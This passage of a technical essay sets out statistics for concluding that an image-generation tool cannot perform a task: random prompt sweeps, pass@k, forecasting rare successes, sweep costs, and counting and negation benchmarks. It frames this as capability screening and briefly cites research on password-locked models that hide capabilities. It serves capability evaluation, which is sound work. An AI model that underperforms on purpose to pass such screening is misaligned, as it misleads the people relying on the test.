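The remedy is to treat the prompts as a sample too. Imagine all the prompts that some group of people might write for the task. Suppose a share f of them are working prompts, each with success rate s, and the rest never succeed. (If the rest do sometimes succeed, a run of nothing but failures becomes even less likely, so this assumption is cautious.)

The tester picks a prompt at random and makes k images from it. All k can fail because it isn't a working prompt, which has probability 1 − f, or because it is one and she was unlucky, which has probability f(1 − s)^k. The two add up to 1 − f(1 − (1 − s)^k). For m independently chosen prompts,

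P(all fail) = [1 − f(1 − (1 − s)^k)]^m

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for m gives the number of prompts she needs, rounded up:

m = ln 0.05 / ln[1 − f(1 − (1 − s)^k)]

If f = 5% and s = 50%, a prompt with one image has a 2.5% chance of producing a success. The chance that 119 such prompts all fail is 0.975¹¹⁹, or just under 0.05, so 119 prompts are enough. The table gives this case and four others, all for f = 5%.

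| Success rate of a working prompt | Images per prompt | Prompts needed | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 119 | 119 |
| 50% | 4 | 63 | 252 |
| 10% | 1 | 598 | 598 |
| 10% | 4 | 173 | 692 |
| 10% | 10 | 91 | 910 |

A tester needs at least 59 prompts, however many images she generates from each, because with fewer she has more than a 5% chance of not trying any prompt that works.

One image per prompt always needs the fewest images, because a failure is evidence against the prompt that produced it. At s = 50%, one failure cuts the chance that a prompt works from 5% to about 2.6%. A second image from that prompt then has a 1.3% chance of success, while an image from a fresh prompt has a 2.5% chance. At s = 10%, a failure is weaker evidence, and the chances are 0.45% and 0.5%. Making four images per prompt instead of one therefore more than doubles the number of images needed at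 s = 50%, but adds only 16% at s = 10%.

Generating several images per prompt saves time when prompts are slow to write. Suppose a tester takes four minutes to write and check a variant and one minute to judge an image (invented timings). For s = 10%, 598 prompts with one image each would take her about 50 hours, while 91 prompts with ten images each would take about 21. For s = 50%, the choice matters little, because 119 prompts with one image each would take about 10 hours and 63 prompts with four each a little over 8. The case for single images is stronger when a language model writes the variants in seconds.

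Generating one image per prompt also removes the need to assume that prompts come in two kinds. With k = 1, the chance that a random prompt succeeds is f × s, which is the average success rate over all prompts, and the rule of three applies directly to that average. If 299 random prompts with one image each all fail, the average is below 1% with 95% confidence, however much the success rate varies between prompts.

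Many testers instead make many images from a few prompts, often one prompt per style. Here is what 300 failures rule out, depending on how the tester spreads them across prompts.

| Sweep of 300 images | Excludes a working share above, if s = 50% | If s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 prompts × 75 images | 53% | 53% |
| 20 prompts × 15 images | 14% | 18% |
| 60 prompts × 5 images | 5.0% | 12% |
| 300 prompts × 1 image | 2.0% | 9.9% |

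A tester who uses four prompts learns a great deal about those four and almost nothing about the rest. Even if half of all the prompts people write worked perfectly, she would still have about a 6% chance of picking four at random that don't. Generating another thousand images from the same four prompts would not lower that chance.

### Choosing the share and the success rate

If the tester has stated what success rate counts as usable, that rate is s. Choosing f is harder, and 5% is less strict than it sounds. If 5% of prompts work, someone who tries 20 different ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. That may not matter for a picture of chairs, but for a diagram that could help someone make a toxin, the tester might want to rule out that even 1% of prompts work 10% of the time, which takes 2,995 prompts with one image each.

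Even that limits only how common working prompts are, not how well the best one works. One prompt in 5,000 might work every time, and if its author posts it on a forum, everyone can copy it. A random sweep is a good model of many people each trying their own words, but not of people who share what they find.

If the tester divides 120 prompts equally among the four styles, the limit on the working share at s = 50% is about 5% for the whole mixture but about 19% for any one style, which has only 30 prompts. She can therefore be less confident that role-play prompts fail than that the whole mixture does.

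### Whose prompts, and how independent

"Fewer than 5% of prompts work" means little unless the tester says where the prompts came from. On the same twelve robot tasks, π0 succeeded 36.1% of the time with the standard instructions, 26.0% with natural phrasings by a vision-language model, 24.5% with deliberately convoluted ones and 23.0% with phrasings by ordinary people. The 36.1% figure is shaky because it rests on only twelve instructions, while the others rest on 72 to 363 phrases each.

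A tester could copy how Watts and Cui collected the human phrases. They showed people a video of the robot completing each task and asked how they would request it from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The respondents never saw the standard wording, so it couldn't influence theirs. The 37 submissions, from people aged 11 to 85, yielded 392 usable phrases. For the chairs, the tester could show people a hand-made picture of the table, tell them that the number and the red chair matter, and ask them to write a prompt. Neither the acquaintances Watts and Cui asked nor a tester's colleagues are a random sample of the people who would use the robot or tool.

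Phrases written by a language model are an easy substitute for human-written ones, and here the two success rates were within three points of each other. That is encouraging, but a similar average doesn't show that the model would produce the unusual prompts, such as the clock face, that a hard task may depend on.

The formula also multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if every prompt is an independent draw. A tester who writes 120 variants in an afternoon repeats her own habits. Suppose the variants fall into 12 families of ten, and each family works or fails as a whole (invented numbers). She then has 12 draws instead of 120, and at s = 50% the smallest working share she can exclude rises from about 5% to 22%.

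Word order alone can create such a family. Another robot study, *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), gave language models the same ten goals in two word orders, with no pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct interpreted all ten correctly in one order, but only four when the instruction began with the reference object, the one the robot had to place something next to. In one case it interpreted the instruction as putting the mustard on the wrong side of the box. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct got all ten right in both orders. If all the tester's variants start with the table and then place the chairs around it, one such weakness could make them all fail. The best protection is to have several people write prompts without seeing each other's.

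Watts and Cui count each instruction once in their significance tests, however many times the robot ran it. This may still overstate the number of independent human phrases, since each submission supplied about ten and one person's phrases tend to be alike.

Images can depend on one another too. In its thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can generate up to eight images from one prompt, and The Decoder reports that characters and objects are supposed to stay the same across them. If the number of chairs also stays the same, eight failures are little more evidence than one. The tester should ask for one image per request.

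If a filter blocks 100 of her 598 prompts, the other 498 represent a narrower population, the prompts that pass the filter.

### When a search finds nothing

The formula assumes that prompts are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to a program that rewrites its prompts after each failure. Watts and Cui searched for the best phrases in three rounds of 16, and from the second round onwards the language model saw all the earlier scores. If all 48 phrases for a task had failed, only the first 16 would have been anything like a random sample. At best, those 16 failures would rule out that more than 17% of phrases work.

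The other 32 might be worth far more than 32 random prompts if the search is good at finding working prompts where they exist, or less if it keeps trying small variations on one bad idea. The tester can find out by running the same search on tasks that she knows the tool can do, but only with a well-chosen prompt. If the search finds a working prompt for 18 out of 20 such tasks (invented figures), its failure on the 11-chair table is meaningful evidence that the tool can't draw it, provided that the tasks are similar enough, but the evidence is weak if the search succeeds on only three.

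The best evidence for a negative result is therefore a random sweep and a search, reported separately. The sweep gives a percentage for a stated population of prompts, and the search covers prompts that hardly anyone would write on a first attempt.

An imperfect judge weakens all these limits because it may have missed a success. Dividing each limit by the judge's sensitivity corrects for this. With the invented sensitivity of 0.80, 59 failures exclude a rate above 6.2% instead of 5%. Keeping the original limits requires 149 prompts instead of 119 in the smaller sweep, and 748 instead of 598 in the larger one.

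### From one image to several tries

Users rarely stop after one bad picture, so a tester may want to know how likely they are to succeed within k tries. People who test code-writing models call this pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most researchers now use. If c out of n outputs succeeded,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

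where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k outputs that contain no success. Suppose that two out of 20 images show the right table (invented figures) and the tester wants pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 images, and 8,568 of them leave out both successes, so pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ gives 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, and the estimator is not.

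The estimator assumes that the tries are independent and that someone can recognise the good picture among the k. It also requires n to be at least k. A tester with several prompts should calculate pass@k for each one before averaging, because a few good prompts and many useless ones can give a different pass@k from a set of mediocre prompts with the same average success rate.

For a negative result the estimator is of no use. If c = 0 it returns zero for every k, whether she made five images or 5,000. She needs the upper limit instead. If n images from a prompt all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one success in k tries is

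1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If all 59 of a tester's images fail, a user who makes 20 images from the same prompt could still have a 64% chance of at least one success. To push that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures for every image she expects the user to make, or 1,169 failures for a user who makes 20. Screening a tool with a few dozen images is therefore weak grounds for releasing it to people who can make hundreds.

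### Forecasting rare successes

A tester might try to predict what a larger sweep would find instead of making all those images. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models. For each query in a small sample, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model produces a specified output. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance of a particular answer without seeing the model give it.

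The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the highest scores in the small sample and extends it to predict the highest probability among many more queries, in some cases a thousand times as many.

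To illustrate the method with invented numbers for the chairs, suppose 10% of prompts succeed at least 0.1% of the time, and 1% succeed at least 1% of the time. Success rates of 0.1% and 1% have scores of −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold step in rarity adds about 0.41. After two more steps, the best prompt in 10,000 would have a score of −0.72, or a success rate of about 13%. A tester who tried 100 prompts would probably have found none with a success rate much above 1%.

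The forecast assumes that the straight line continues, and it can fail if a rare kind of prompt works differently from the rest, as the clock-face prompt might. With image tools, the forecast is also harder to make in the first place. Countless different pictures show a correct table, and commercial tools don't give users the probability of any of them, so the tester has to estimate each prompt's success rate by counting successes. Measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of images per prompt, and if every image has failed, she has no points to draw a line through. After a few successes, the method can help her estimate how much better the best prompt might be.

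### Sweeps across many tasks

Researchers who test language models have also moved away from relying on one prompt. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that the choice of paraphrase could change which model scored best. The paper argues that the right summary score depends on its use, since someone choosing a prompt for one product cares about the best score, while someone who needs a model to work with any wording cares more about the average. Screening for harmful abilities requires something close to the best score, after a retest to correct for luck.

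Running every prompt on every task is expensive. In *Efficient Multi-Prompt Evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) test only some of the combinations and estimate the rest. In its simplest form, their model gives each prompt i a quality aᵢ and each task j a difficulty bⱼ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − bⱼ))

A prompt of quality 1 on a task of difficulty 3 would succeed 12% of the time. Each result helps to estimate both the prompt's quality and the task's difficulty, so the method needs few results for each prompt-task pair. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 prompt templates with about as many evaluations as running two templates in full.

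A tester could apply this to tables with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 chairs. With 100 prompt templates, she would have 500 combinations and might make images for a quarter of them. Templates that do well with 9 chairs are good candidates for more images with 11.

The simple version assumes that a better prompt is better for every task. This is false for the clock-face prompt, which suits 11 or 12 chairs but is useless for 13. The method also can't give a precise difficulty from failures alone. If no image with 11 chairs succeeds, the data give only a lower bound on the difficulty, and any precise figure comes from the easier tables and the shape of the formula.

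### What a sweep costs

Image fees rarely justify a small sweep. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed both versions of GPT-Image-2.6 at $30 per million image output tokens. The example image in the calculator in OpenAI's API guide uses 823 tokens and costs $0.0247, though the number of tokens varies with quality and size. At $5 per million text tokens, a 60-token prompt adds $0.0003. For Nano Banana 2.1, Google charges $0.0336 per image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and half as much for batch requests, and it charges extra for text and thinking tokens.

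The quality setting affects the price more than the choice of company does. When GPT Image 2 came out in April, a square image cost $0.006 at low quality, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high, according to The Decoder. A sweep of 598 images would have cost $3.59 at low quality and $126 at high. But if low quality makes thin chair legs merge, the cheaper sweep tests the setting more than the tool. OpenAI's prompting guide advises developers to compare quality levels before they rewrite a prompt. The complexity setting has no separate fee, and GPT-Image-2.6 uses the highest level unless the user changes it, so lowering it may save time but not money.

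The guide also recommends measuring the cost per accepted image, which is the price of an image divided by the success rate. At $0.0247 per image, 299 failures from a prompt show that each success would cost at least about $2.50 in fees, which would not stop someone who needs only one dangerous diagram.

Generating and judging the images can take hours, even when the fees are small. Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* reports that the faster version of GPT-Image-2.6 can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. At that speed, 598 images requested one after another would take about an hour. OpenAI warns that complex prompts can take up to two minutes, and if every prompt took that long, the same images would take about 20 hours. A person who judges one image a minute needs about ten hours, unless an automatic judge first picks out the likely successes.

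The table assumes independent prompts, a perfect judge and the prices above of $0.0247 and $0.0336 per image.

| What zero successes exclude, at 95% confidence | Prompts × images | GPT-Image-2.6 | Nano Banana 2.1 | Hours to judge by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rate above 5%, for one prompt | 1 × 59 | $1.46 | $1.98 | 1 |
| A rate above 1%, for one prompt | 1 × 299 | $7.38 | $10.05 | 5 |
| 5% of prompts working half the time | 119 × 1 | $2.94 | $4.00 | 2 |
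| The same, with fewer prompts | 63 × 4 | $6.22 | $8.47 | 4 |
| 5% of prompts working a tenth of the time | 598 × 1 | $14.76 | $20.09 | 10 |
| The same, with fewer prompts | 173 × 4 | $17.09 | $23.25 | 12 |
| The same, with fewer still | 91 × 10 | $22.47 | $30.58 | 15 |
| 1% of prompts working a tenth of the time | 2,995 × 1 | $73.95 | $100.63 | 50 |

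## Tasks on which rewording helps little

For some tasks, researchers have tried several wordings with little gain. Counting is the best-studied case. Splitting the number into smaller ones mostly lowered scores in T2ICountBench, and the rewriting loop in ConceptMix++ improved counting only a little. Generators also often fail at negation ("a desk without a lamp") and at unusual versions of familiar things, such as a wine glass filled to the brim.

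Whether rewording helps can depend on where in the tool the request gets lost. If the encoder drops the number given in a prompt, a different description may get it through. But if the number reaches the generator and the generator never learned to use it, more rewordings will probably fail in the same way.

### Counting from one to a hundred

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) introduced a far larger counting test than earlier ones. A program wrote its 640,000 prompts, each of which specifies 1 to 100 objects of one or two kinds, drawn from 1,600 kinds in all. Each basic prompt has a free-form version and a version that names a layout (a grid, a scene or a random arrangement). Both versions also have a modified form with added words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped".

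Three object detectors judge the images. Each detection adds its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to the count, and the program averages the three totals. For a prompt with one kind of object, the score is

score = 1 − |estimated count − requested count| / requested count

with a minimum of zero. If the prompt specifies 20 raccoons and the estimate is 15, the image scores 0.75, although a tester with a strict criterion would fail it. A perfect image can also lose marks, because ten apples that each detector finds with a confidence of 0.8 count as eight. The scores therefore show how performance changes with the number, but they aren't success rates.

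| Method (one kind of object) | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] are openly published models. CountGen and Bounded Attention are methods for controlling how many objects appear or where they go. They score higher than the plain models, but as the number of objects rises, they lose about as large a share of their score as the plain models do. None of the five commercial systems reached 0.75 in the first range or exceeded 0.16 in the last.

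The commercial results are a poor guide to current tools. Wadhwa and colleagues collected those images between January 2025 and July 2026, and the OpenAI images date from the first two months, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3. The scores for more than 50 objects are also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people who counted the same images reached 0.82 for 1 to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and only 0.33 for 76 to 100. Where people disagree about the number of objects, a detector's count is no more reliable. The 11-chair table falls in the range where the counts are most reliable, although an average over 1 to 25 objects mixes very easy prompts with hard ones.

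Among the prompts that specified a layout, grids scored 0.45 on average, random arrangements 0.32 and scenes 0.31. Wadhwa and colleagues give no matching figure for the free-form prompts, so the result doesn't show that adding a grid works better than leaving the layout open. In T2ICountBench, adding a grid lowered the average score, so a sweep that includes grids should also include the plain wording.

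They also report that the worst layout scored 57% below the best on average. This overstates the effect of layout, because they pick the best and worst separately within each small group of prompts, where luck widens the gap.

### Why crowded pictures might lose objects

Wadhwa and colleagues propose a simple model of how objects go missing. Imagine that a picture has M places where an object can stand apart from the others, and that the generator puts each of n requested objects in a random place. If two objects land in the same place, they merge into one. The chance that all n stay separate is

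P(no merging) = (1 − 1/M) × (1 − 2/M) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/M)

and the average number of objects lost is about n(n − 1) / 2M, as long as n is much smaller than M.

Suppose the picture of the table has 50 such places (an invented figure). All eleven chairs then stay separate in 31% of images, and the average image loses about one chair. Doubling the number of chairs to 22 roughly quadruples the average loss, to about four.

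A layout instruction could help by making the generator look for a free place for each chair. In the model, the generator does this with probability λ and otherwise picks a place at random, which multiplies the average loss by about 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, also an invented value, the average loss falls to about a fifth of a chair, and all eleven chairs stay separate in 80% of images instead of 31%.

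The better scores for grids fit this model but may have other explanations. A grid may lead the generator to draw larger objects on a plainer background, where detectors find them more easily. The model also covers only missing objects, so it can't explain a table with twelve chairs. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge both limits and present merging as one possible mechanism.

### What a number word changes past ten

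The merging model assumes that the generator at least tries to draw the requested number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested this assumption on five open models, using short prompts such as "a photo of twelve cream pitchers". They kept the object and the starting noise fixed and changed one thing at a time, such as the number. People who hadn't seen the prompts counted the objects in 3,088 of the images.

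Checking for an exact count is a weak test when the number is large, because a model that follows the number loosely and one that ignores it will both nearly always miss. Yue and Vance therefore generated pairs of images from the same noise, with a larger number in one prompt than in the other. Among pairs whose object counts differed, they measured the share in which the larger number produced more objects, which they call the order. The order is 100% if the larger number always produces more objects and about 50% if the number has no effect on the count.

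For comparison, a simulated loose estimator aims at the requested number but is typically off by a factor of about 1.35 to 1.6. With requests from 12 to 25, it would score 72% to 80% on order.

| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Exact, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
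| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

All five models follow the requested number when it is small. Above ten, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still follow it about as well as the loose estimator would, while FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following it. The margins of error are wide (65% to 90% for Qwen-Image's 78%) because the figures come from only 16 kinds of object per model, but the gap between the best two models and the worst two is convincing.

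Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between four and nine objects whether the prompt specified twelve or thirty. Changing the number in the prompt changed the count about as much as a new seed did, and in no consistent direction. Writing "12" instead of "twelve" had an effect of the same size. Someone comparing two such images could easily think that a new wording had worked, when any small change would have moved the count as far.

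Yue and Vance then looked for the stage at which this model loses the number. One of the model's text encoders preserves enough information that a simple statistical method, applied to its output, put large numbers in the right order in 89% of pairs. The number also reaches the generator early enough to affect the count. When Yue and Vance swapped in another large number for only the first five of the 40 denoising steps, the count changed in 64% of cases, but only 46% of those changes were toward the new number. The generator responds to the number but hasn't learned whether to raise or lower the count.

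Yue and Vance amplified the effect of the number word, which kept small numbers in order but did not change the results for large ones. They also trained the model further on 1,653 of its own pictures, labelled with the correct counts. It learned to count up to about twelve, the most common number in that training set, but when people counted the objects, it followed larger numbers no better than before. When they shuffled the labels, the model drew about 35 objects for every request from 12 to 25. It can therefore draw large groups, but it lacks a link between a particular large number and a group of that size.

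They also tried a few rewordings of prompts for 12, 20 and 30 objects and scored the images with a detector. Prompts with the number in digits produced the exact count in 2.6% of images, and prompts that described a grid, such as "three rows of four" for twelve, did so in 6.2%. They generated 192 images for each wording, one for each of 64 kinds of object at each number, so those rates are about 5 and 12 successes, and the difference could be chance. Adding the word "tiny" seemed to improve the order, but only according to two of their three detectors. They didn't test a prompt that gives each object its own position, as the clock face does.

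The model drew the right number of objects much more often when it was given the number as a picture. Yue and Vance made a grid with the right number of objects, covered it with noise and had the model start from that instead of from pure noise. People found the requested number in 59% of the finished images, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. When the grid held one number and the prompt gave another, the image matched the prompt in at most 3.5% of cases. When the prompt named a different kind of object, however, the model usually repainted the objects to match. For this model at these numbers, the number of objects therefore depends on the starting picture rather than the prompt.

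This result clearly shows the difference between "no prompt works" and "no input works". It also counts against merging as the generator's main problem. With 50 places in the picture, merging would let the number of visible objects rise from about 11 to 23 as the request went from 12 to 30, but the actual number didn't grow. Merging with only eight places would produce similarly flat counts, but the generator has room for more than eight objects, since it can draw up to thirty when it starts from a grid.

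The weaker models stop drawing the requested number of objects at around eleven. In another test by Yue and Vance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew exactly eleven objects in 2% of images at 512 by 512 pixels and in 15% at 1,024 by 1,024. The second figure comes from only 48 images, with the objects counted by a detector. Still, changing the image size made a bigger difference in that test than any rewording did for numbers above ten. At a rate of 15%, a dozen images would have an 86% chance of including at least one with the right number, although also asking for a round table and a red chair would make the task harder.

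The same comparison can help a tester decide when to stop rewording. She could ask for tables with 8, 11, 14 and 17 chairs, using the same 20 seeds for each, and check whether the average number of chairs rises. If the tool has no seed setting, she can average over a larger set of images. If the average rises with the number requested, that number is affecting the image, and more images or a better layout may well produce eleven chairs. If the average stays flat, an image with eleven chairs would be luck, and she has good reason to work on something other than wording.

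She has to run the test on her own tool because Yue and Vance tested no closed commercial models, used one prompt template, and asked for only one kind of object at a time.

### When the prompt names what to leave out

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well image generators follow negations. Its 4,800 prompts come in positive and negated versions, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Other prompts negate a material or a relation between two objects ("the backpack is not above the parking meter"). An image passes only if every named object appears, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

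They made four images per prompt with each of eleven configurations of open models, 211,200 in all, and scored them automatically using detectors and geometric rules. On 600 images, the automatic scores agreed with the majority of three annotators slightly better than a single annotator agreed with the other two.

Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. The drop ranged from 0.4 points for Janus-Pro-7B to 43.8 points for FLUX.2-klein-9B, which fell from 72.8% to 29.0%. The two exceptions were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that was already weak on the positive prompts. For 41.5% of all failed statements, positive and negated, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

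Performance fell most for colour, with the models drawing a requested colour in 85.0% of images but avoiding a forbidden one in only 31.3%. This is worse than ignoring the phrase, since a model that dropped "non-red" and picked one of the test's ten colours at random would pass about 90% of the time. That baseline could be lower in practice, because many objects have a usual colour and some of the prompts forbade it. But 31.3% is so far below 90% that naming a colour almost certainly makes the models more likely to draw that colour, even when the prompt forbids it. Elfatairy and colleagues didn't run the prompts with the colour left out, which would have settled the point, but they suggest doing so as a future control.

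They didn't test affirmative rewording either, because they kept the templates fixed so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the comparison. But their positive prompts give a good idea of its effect. Someone who wants a cup that isn't red can ask for a blue one, and the models drew the requested colour 85% of the time. Rewording of this kind would probably raise the success rate from about 31% to somewhere near 85%.

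Negation therefore only partly belongs on this list. Small changes to a negated phrase may do little, but rewriting the prompt without the negation should often work. The likely gain depends on the condition. For nearness, the models managed 45.8% of the positive statements and 43.2% of the negated ones, so replacing "not near" with "far from" is unlikely to help much. Some conditions have no convenient positive version. "An office with no screens" can become a list of everything in the office, but the generator could still add a screen.

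Forbidden objects are the subject of Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. Their benchmark, T2I-NSI, pairs prompts such as "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road". They made 916,272 images with six generators. Three programs then rated how strongly each image showed the concept in question, here the ambulance. The score for a pair is

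NSI = rating of the positive image − rating of the negated image

An ideal tool would score 1. A tool that draws the ambulance both times would score about 0, and one that draws it only when told not to would score below 0.

The three open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored 0.090. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about three and a half times as high as the average open model, so the commercial lead is probably real. But one of the three rating programs gave nearly every image a rating close to 0.6, whatever the image showed, which pushes all the differences toward zero. The scores therefore don't mean that the tools follow a negation 4% or 9% of the time.

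The human ratings are easier to interpret. Annotators judged images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 for 300 pairs of prompts. In 87.3% of the images made from negated prompts, the thing the prompt excluded was still visible. Annotators often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the rate is almost certainly high.

Inversion, where the thing appears only in the negated image, was rare. People found it in 3 of 600 cases. The automatic judge found it in 5 of about 456,000, but it could label a pair as inverted only if it gave the positive image a very low rating, which happened in about 0.6% of pairs. The human check is therefore better evidence that inversion is rare. If tools did invert negation, users could get what they wanted by asking for the opposite, but the open models mostly drew nearly the same picture with and without the negation.

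Gautam and colleagues also compared three ways of expressing the negation. This is the nearest either study comes to a test of affirmative rewording.

| Form of negation | FLUX.2 | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word with the opposite meaning ("dirty" for "clean") | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| A prefix or suffix ("unlit") | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| "No" or "not" | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

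Opposites did best in all three models, which supports asking for a dirty plate instead of one that isn't clean. But the three groups contain different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The first group also includes sentences such as "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing", which still mention a tiger. A plain description of an empty clearing would be a fairer test, but Gautam and colleagues didn't include one.

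It is less clear where a negation gets lost than where a number does. The text encoder may be responsible, because encoders of the kind used in early Stable Diffusion have trouble telling a caption from its negation. Elfatairy and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an encoder trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also used different guidance weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, but it suggests that a better encoder isn't enough if the generator can't use its output.

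A prompt rewriter may avoid the problem by replacing "no lamp" with a description of a bare desk, and the tester can check the revised prompt for this change. Gemini-3-Pro-Image's results in LogicVal suggest that newer models may also need less help, though a lamp in an office could be harder to leave out than a plain shape.

### Clocks, wine glasses and the effect of a new model

Advertisers usually photograph watches with the hands at about ten past ten, and photographs of wine rarely show a glass filled to the brim. As a result, users have asked image generators for a clock showing another time and got one showing 10:10, or asked for a completely full glass and got one about half full. With DALL-E 3, stronger wording such as "overflowing" often did not make the glass any fuller.

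A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Consider only two possible pictures, a clock at 3:40 and a clock at 10:10. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model trained to imitate its data draws the first one are

odds of 3:40 = (how strongly the words point to 3:40) × (3:40 pictures / 10:10 pictures in the data)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data have 99 clocks at 10:10 for every clock at 3:40, and that the model has learned that a caption containing "3:40" is ten times as likely for a picture showing 3:40 as for one showing 10:10. Given that caption, the odds of 3:40 against 10:10 are 10 to 99, so the model draws 3:40 about 9% of the time. Writing "exactly 3:40" doesn't help much if the model has learned to treat that phrase as no stronger evidence of the time shown than "3:40". A prompt that describes the hands, with the short one between three and four and the long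 one on the eight, might help if captions in the data use such descriptions.

A new model can change the first factor. If its developer trains it on captions that state the time correctly, "3:40" might favor the right picture over the wrong one by a factor of 1,000. The odds would then be 1,000/99, and the same prompt would work 91% of the time.

Changing the model seems to have helped with requests for a full wine glass. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into GPT-4o, and users soon posted pictures of glasses filled to the brim. Many of them found that the new model still had trouble with clocks. These are anecdotes, with no record of how many attempts each picture took, and they don't show how reliably GPT-Image-2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1 handles either request. A tester can check by asking for a full glass and for clocks showing several different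 times. Those times should exclude 10:10, because a tool may draw it whatever time is requested.

Yue and Vance's results include a better-documented change between two models from Black Forest Labs. When the prompt specified twenty objects, half of the images from FLUX.1-dev, released in 2024, had three or fewer. With the same prompts, the typical image from FLUX.2 [klein], released in 2026, had 19. The newer model ran at a higher resolution, which may explain part of the improvement, and for prompts specifying more than ten objects, only 13% of its images had the exact number. But someone who had tried every wording on FLUX.1-dev and concluded that the number in the prompt made no difference would have been wrong about its successor. When the prompt specified thirty objects, though, the typical image from FLUX.2 [klein] had only nine.

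## Testing beyond the prompt when every prompt fails

If no prompt in a sweep produces a table with eleven chairs, the tester can stop rewording and instead raise the tool's reasoning effort, try more seeds, correct a picture over several turns, supply a sketch, have another program plan the scene, or train the model further. Later steps in this list generally take more resources. Their results are also generally harder to interpret, because each step gives the tool more help, and the help may contain the answer.

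Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest that a language model has a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. Giving an image tool a drawing of eleven chairs, rather than just asking for eleven chairs, would provide the capability in much the same way.

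### More reasoning and more seeds

If a tool plans before it draws, the tester can rerun some failed prompts at the highest reasoning level. GPT-Image-2.6 uses its highest complexity level by default, so her sweep has already covered this unless she lowered the setting. A success shows that the product can do the task from words alone in that mode. After a failure, she can check the revised prompt, if the tool returns it, to see which stage probably went wrong. For example, if she asked for eleven chairs and got ten, the problem is probably the generator if the revised prompt lists eleven positions, and the planner if it contains "about a dozen chairs".

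Published tests that vary only an image model's reasoning effort are hard to find, so the tester has to run her own comparison, using the same prompts and the same number of images at each effort level.

Trying more seeds gives a rare success more chances to appear without changing the tool. A success is easy to interpret because the tool received only words and random noise. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* measured the gain on three open models, using an automatic scorer called ImageReward to choose among the images. The table shows people's scores for how well the chosen images matched the prompt.

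| Model | One image | Best of four | Pruned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43% | 59% | 62% |
| SDXL | 53% | 68% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 79% | 83% | 84% |

The pruned search starts eight images, keeps the best four after a quarter of the denoising steps, and keeps the best two after half. This takes as much computing as generating four complete images (8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4). It works because the rough layout settles early, but it requires access to the unfinished images, which commercial tools don't normally provide.

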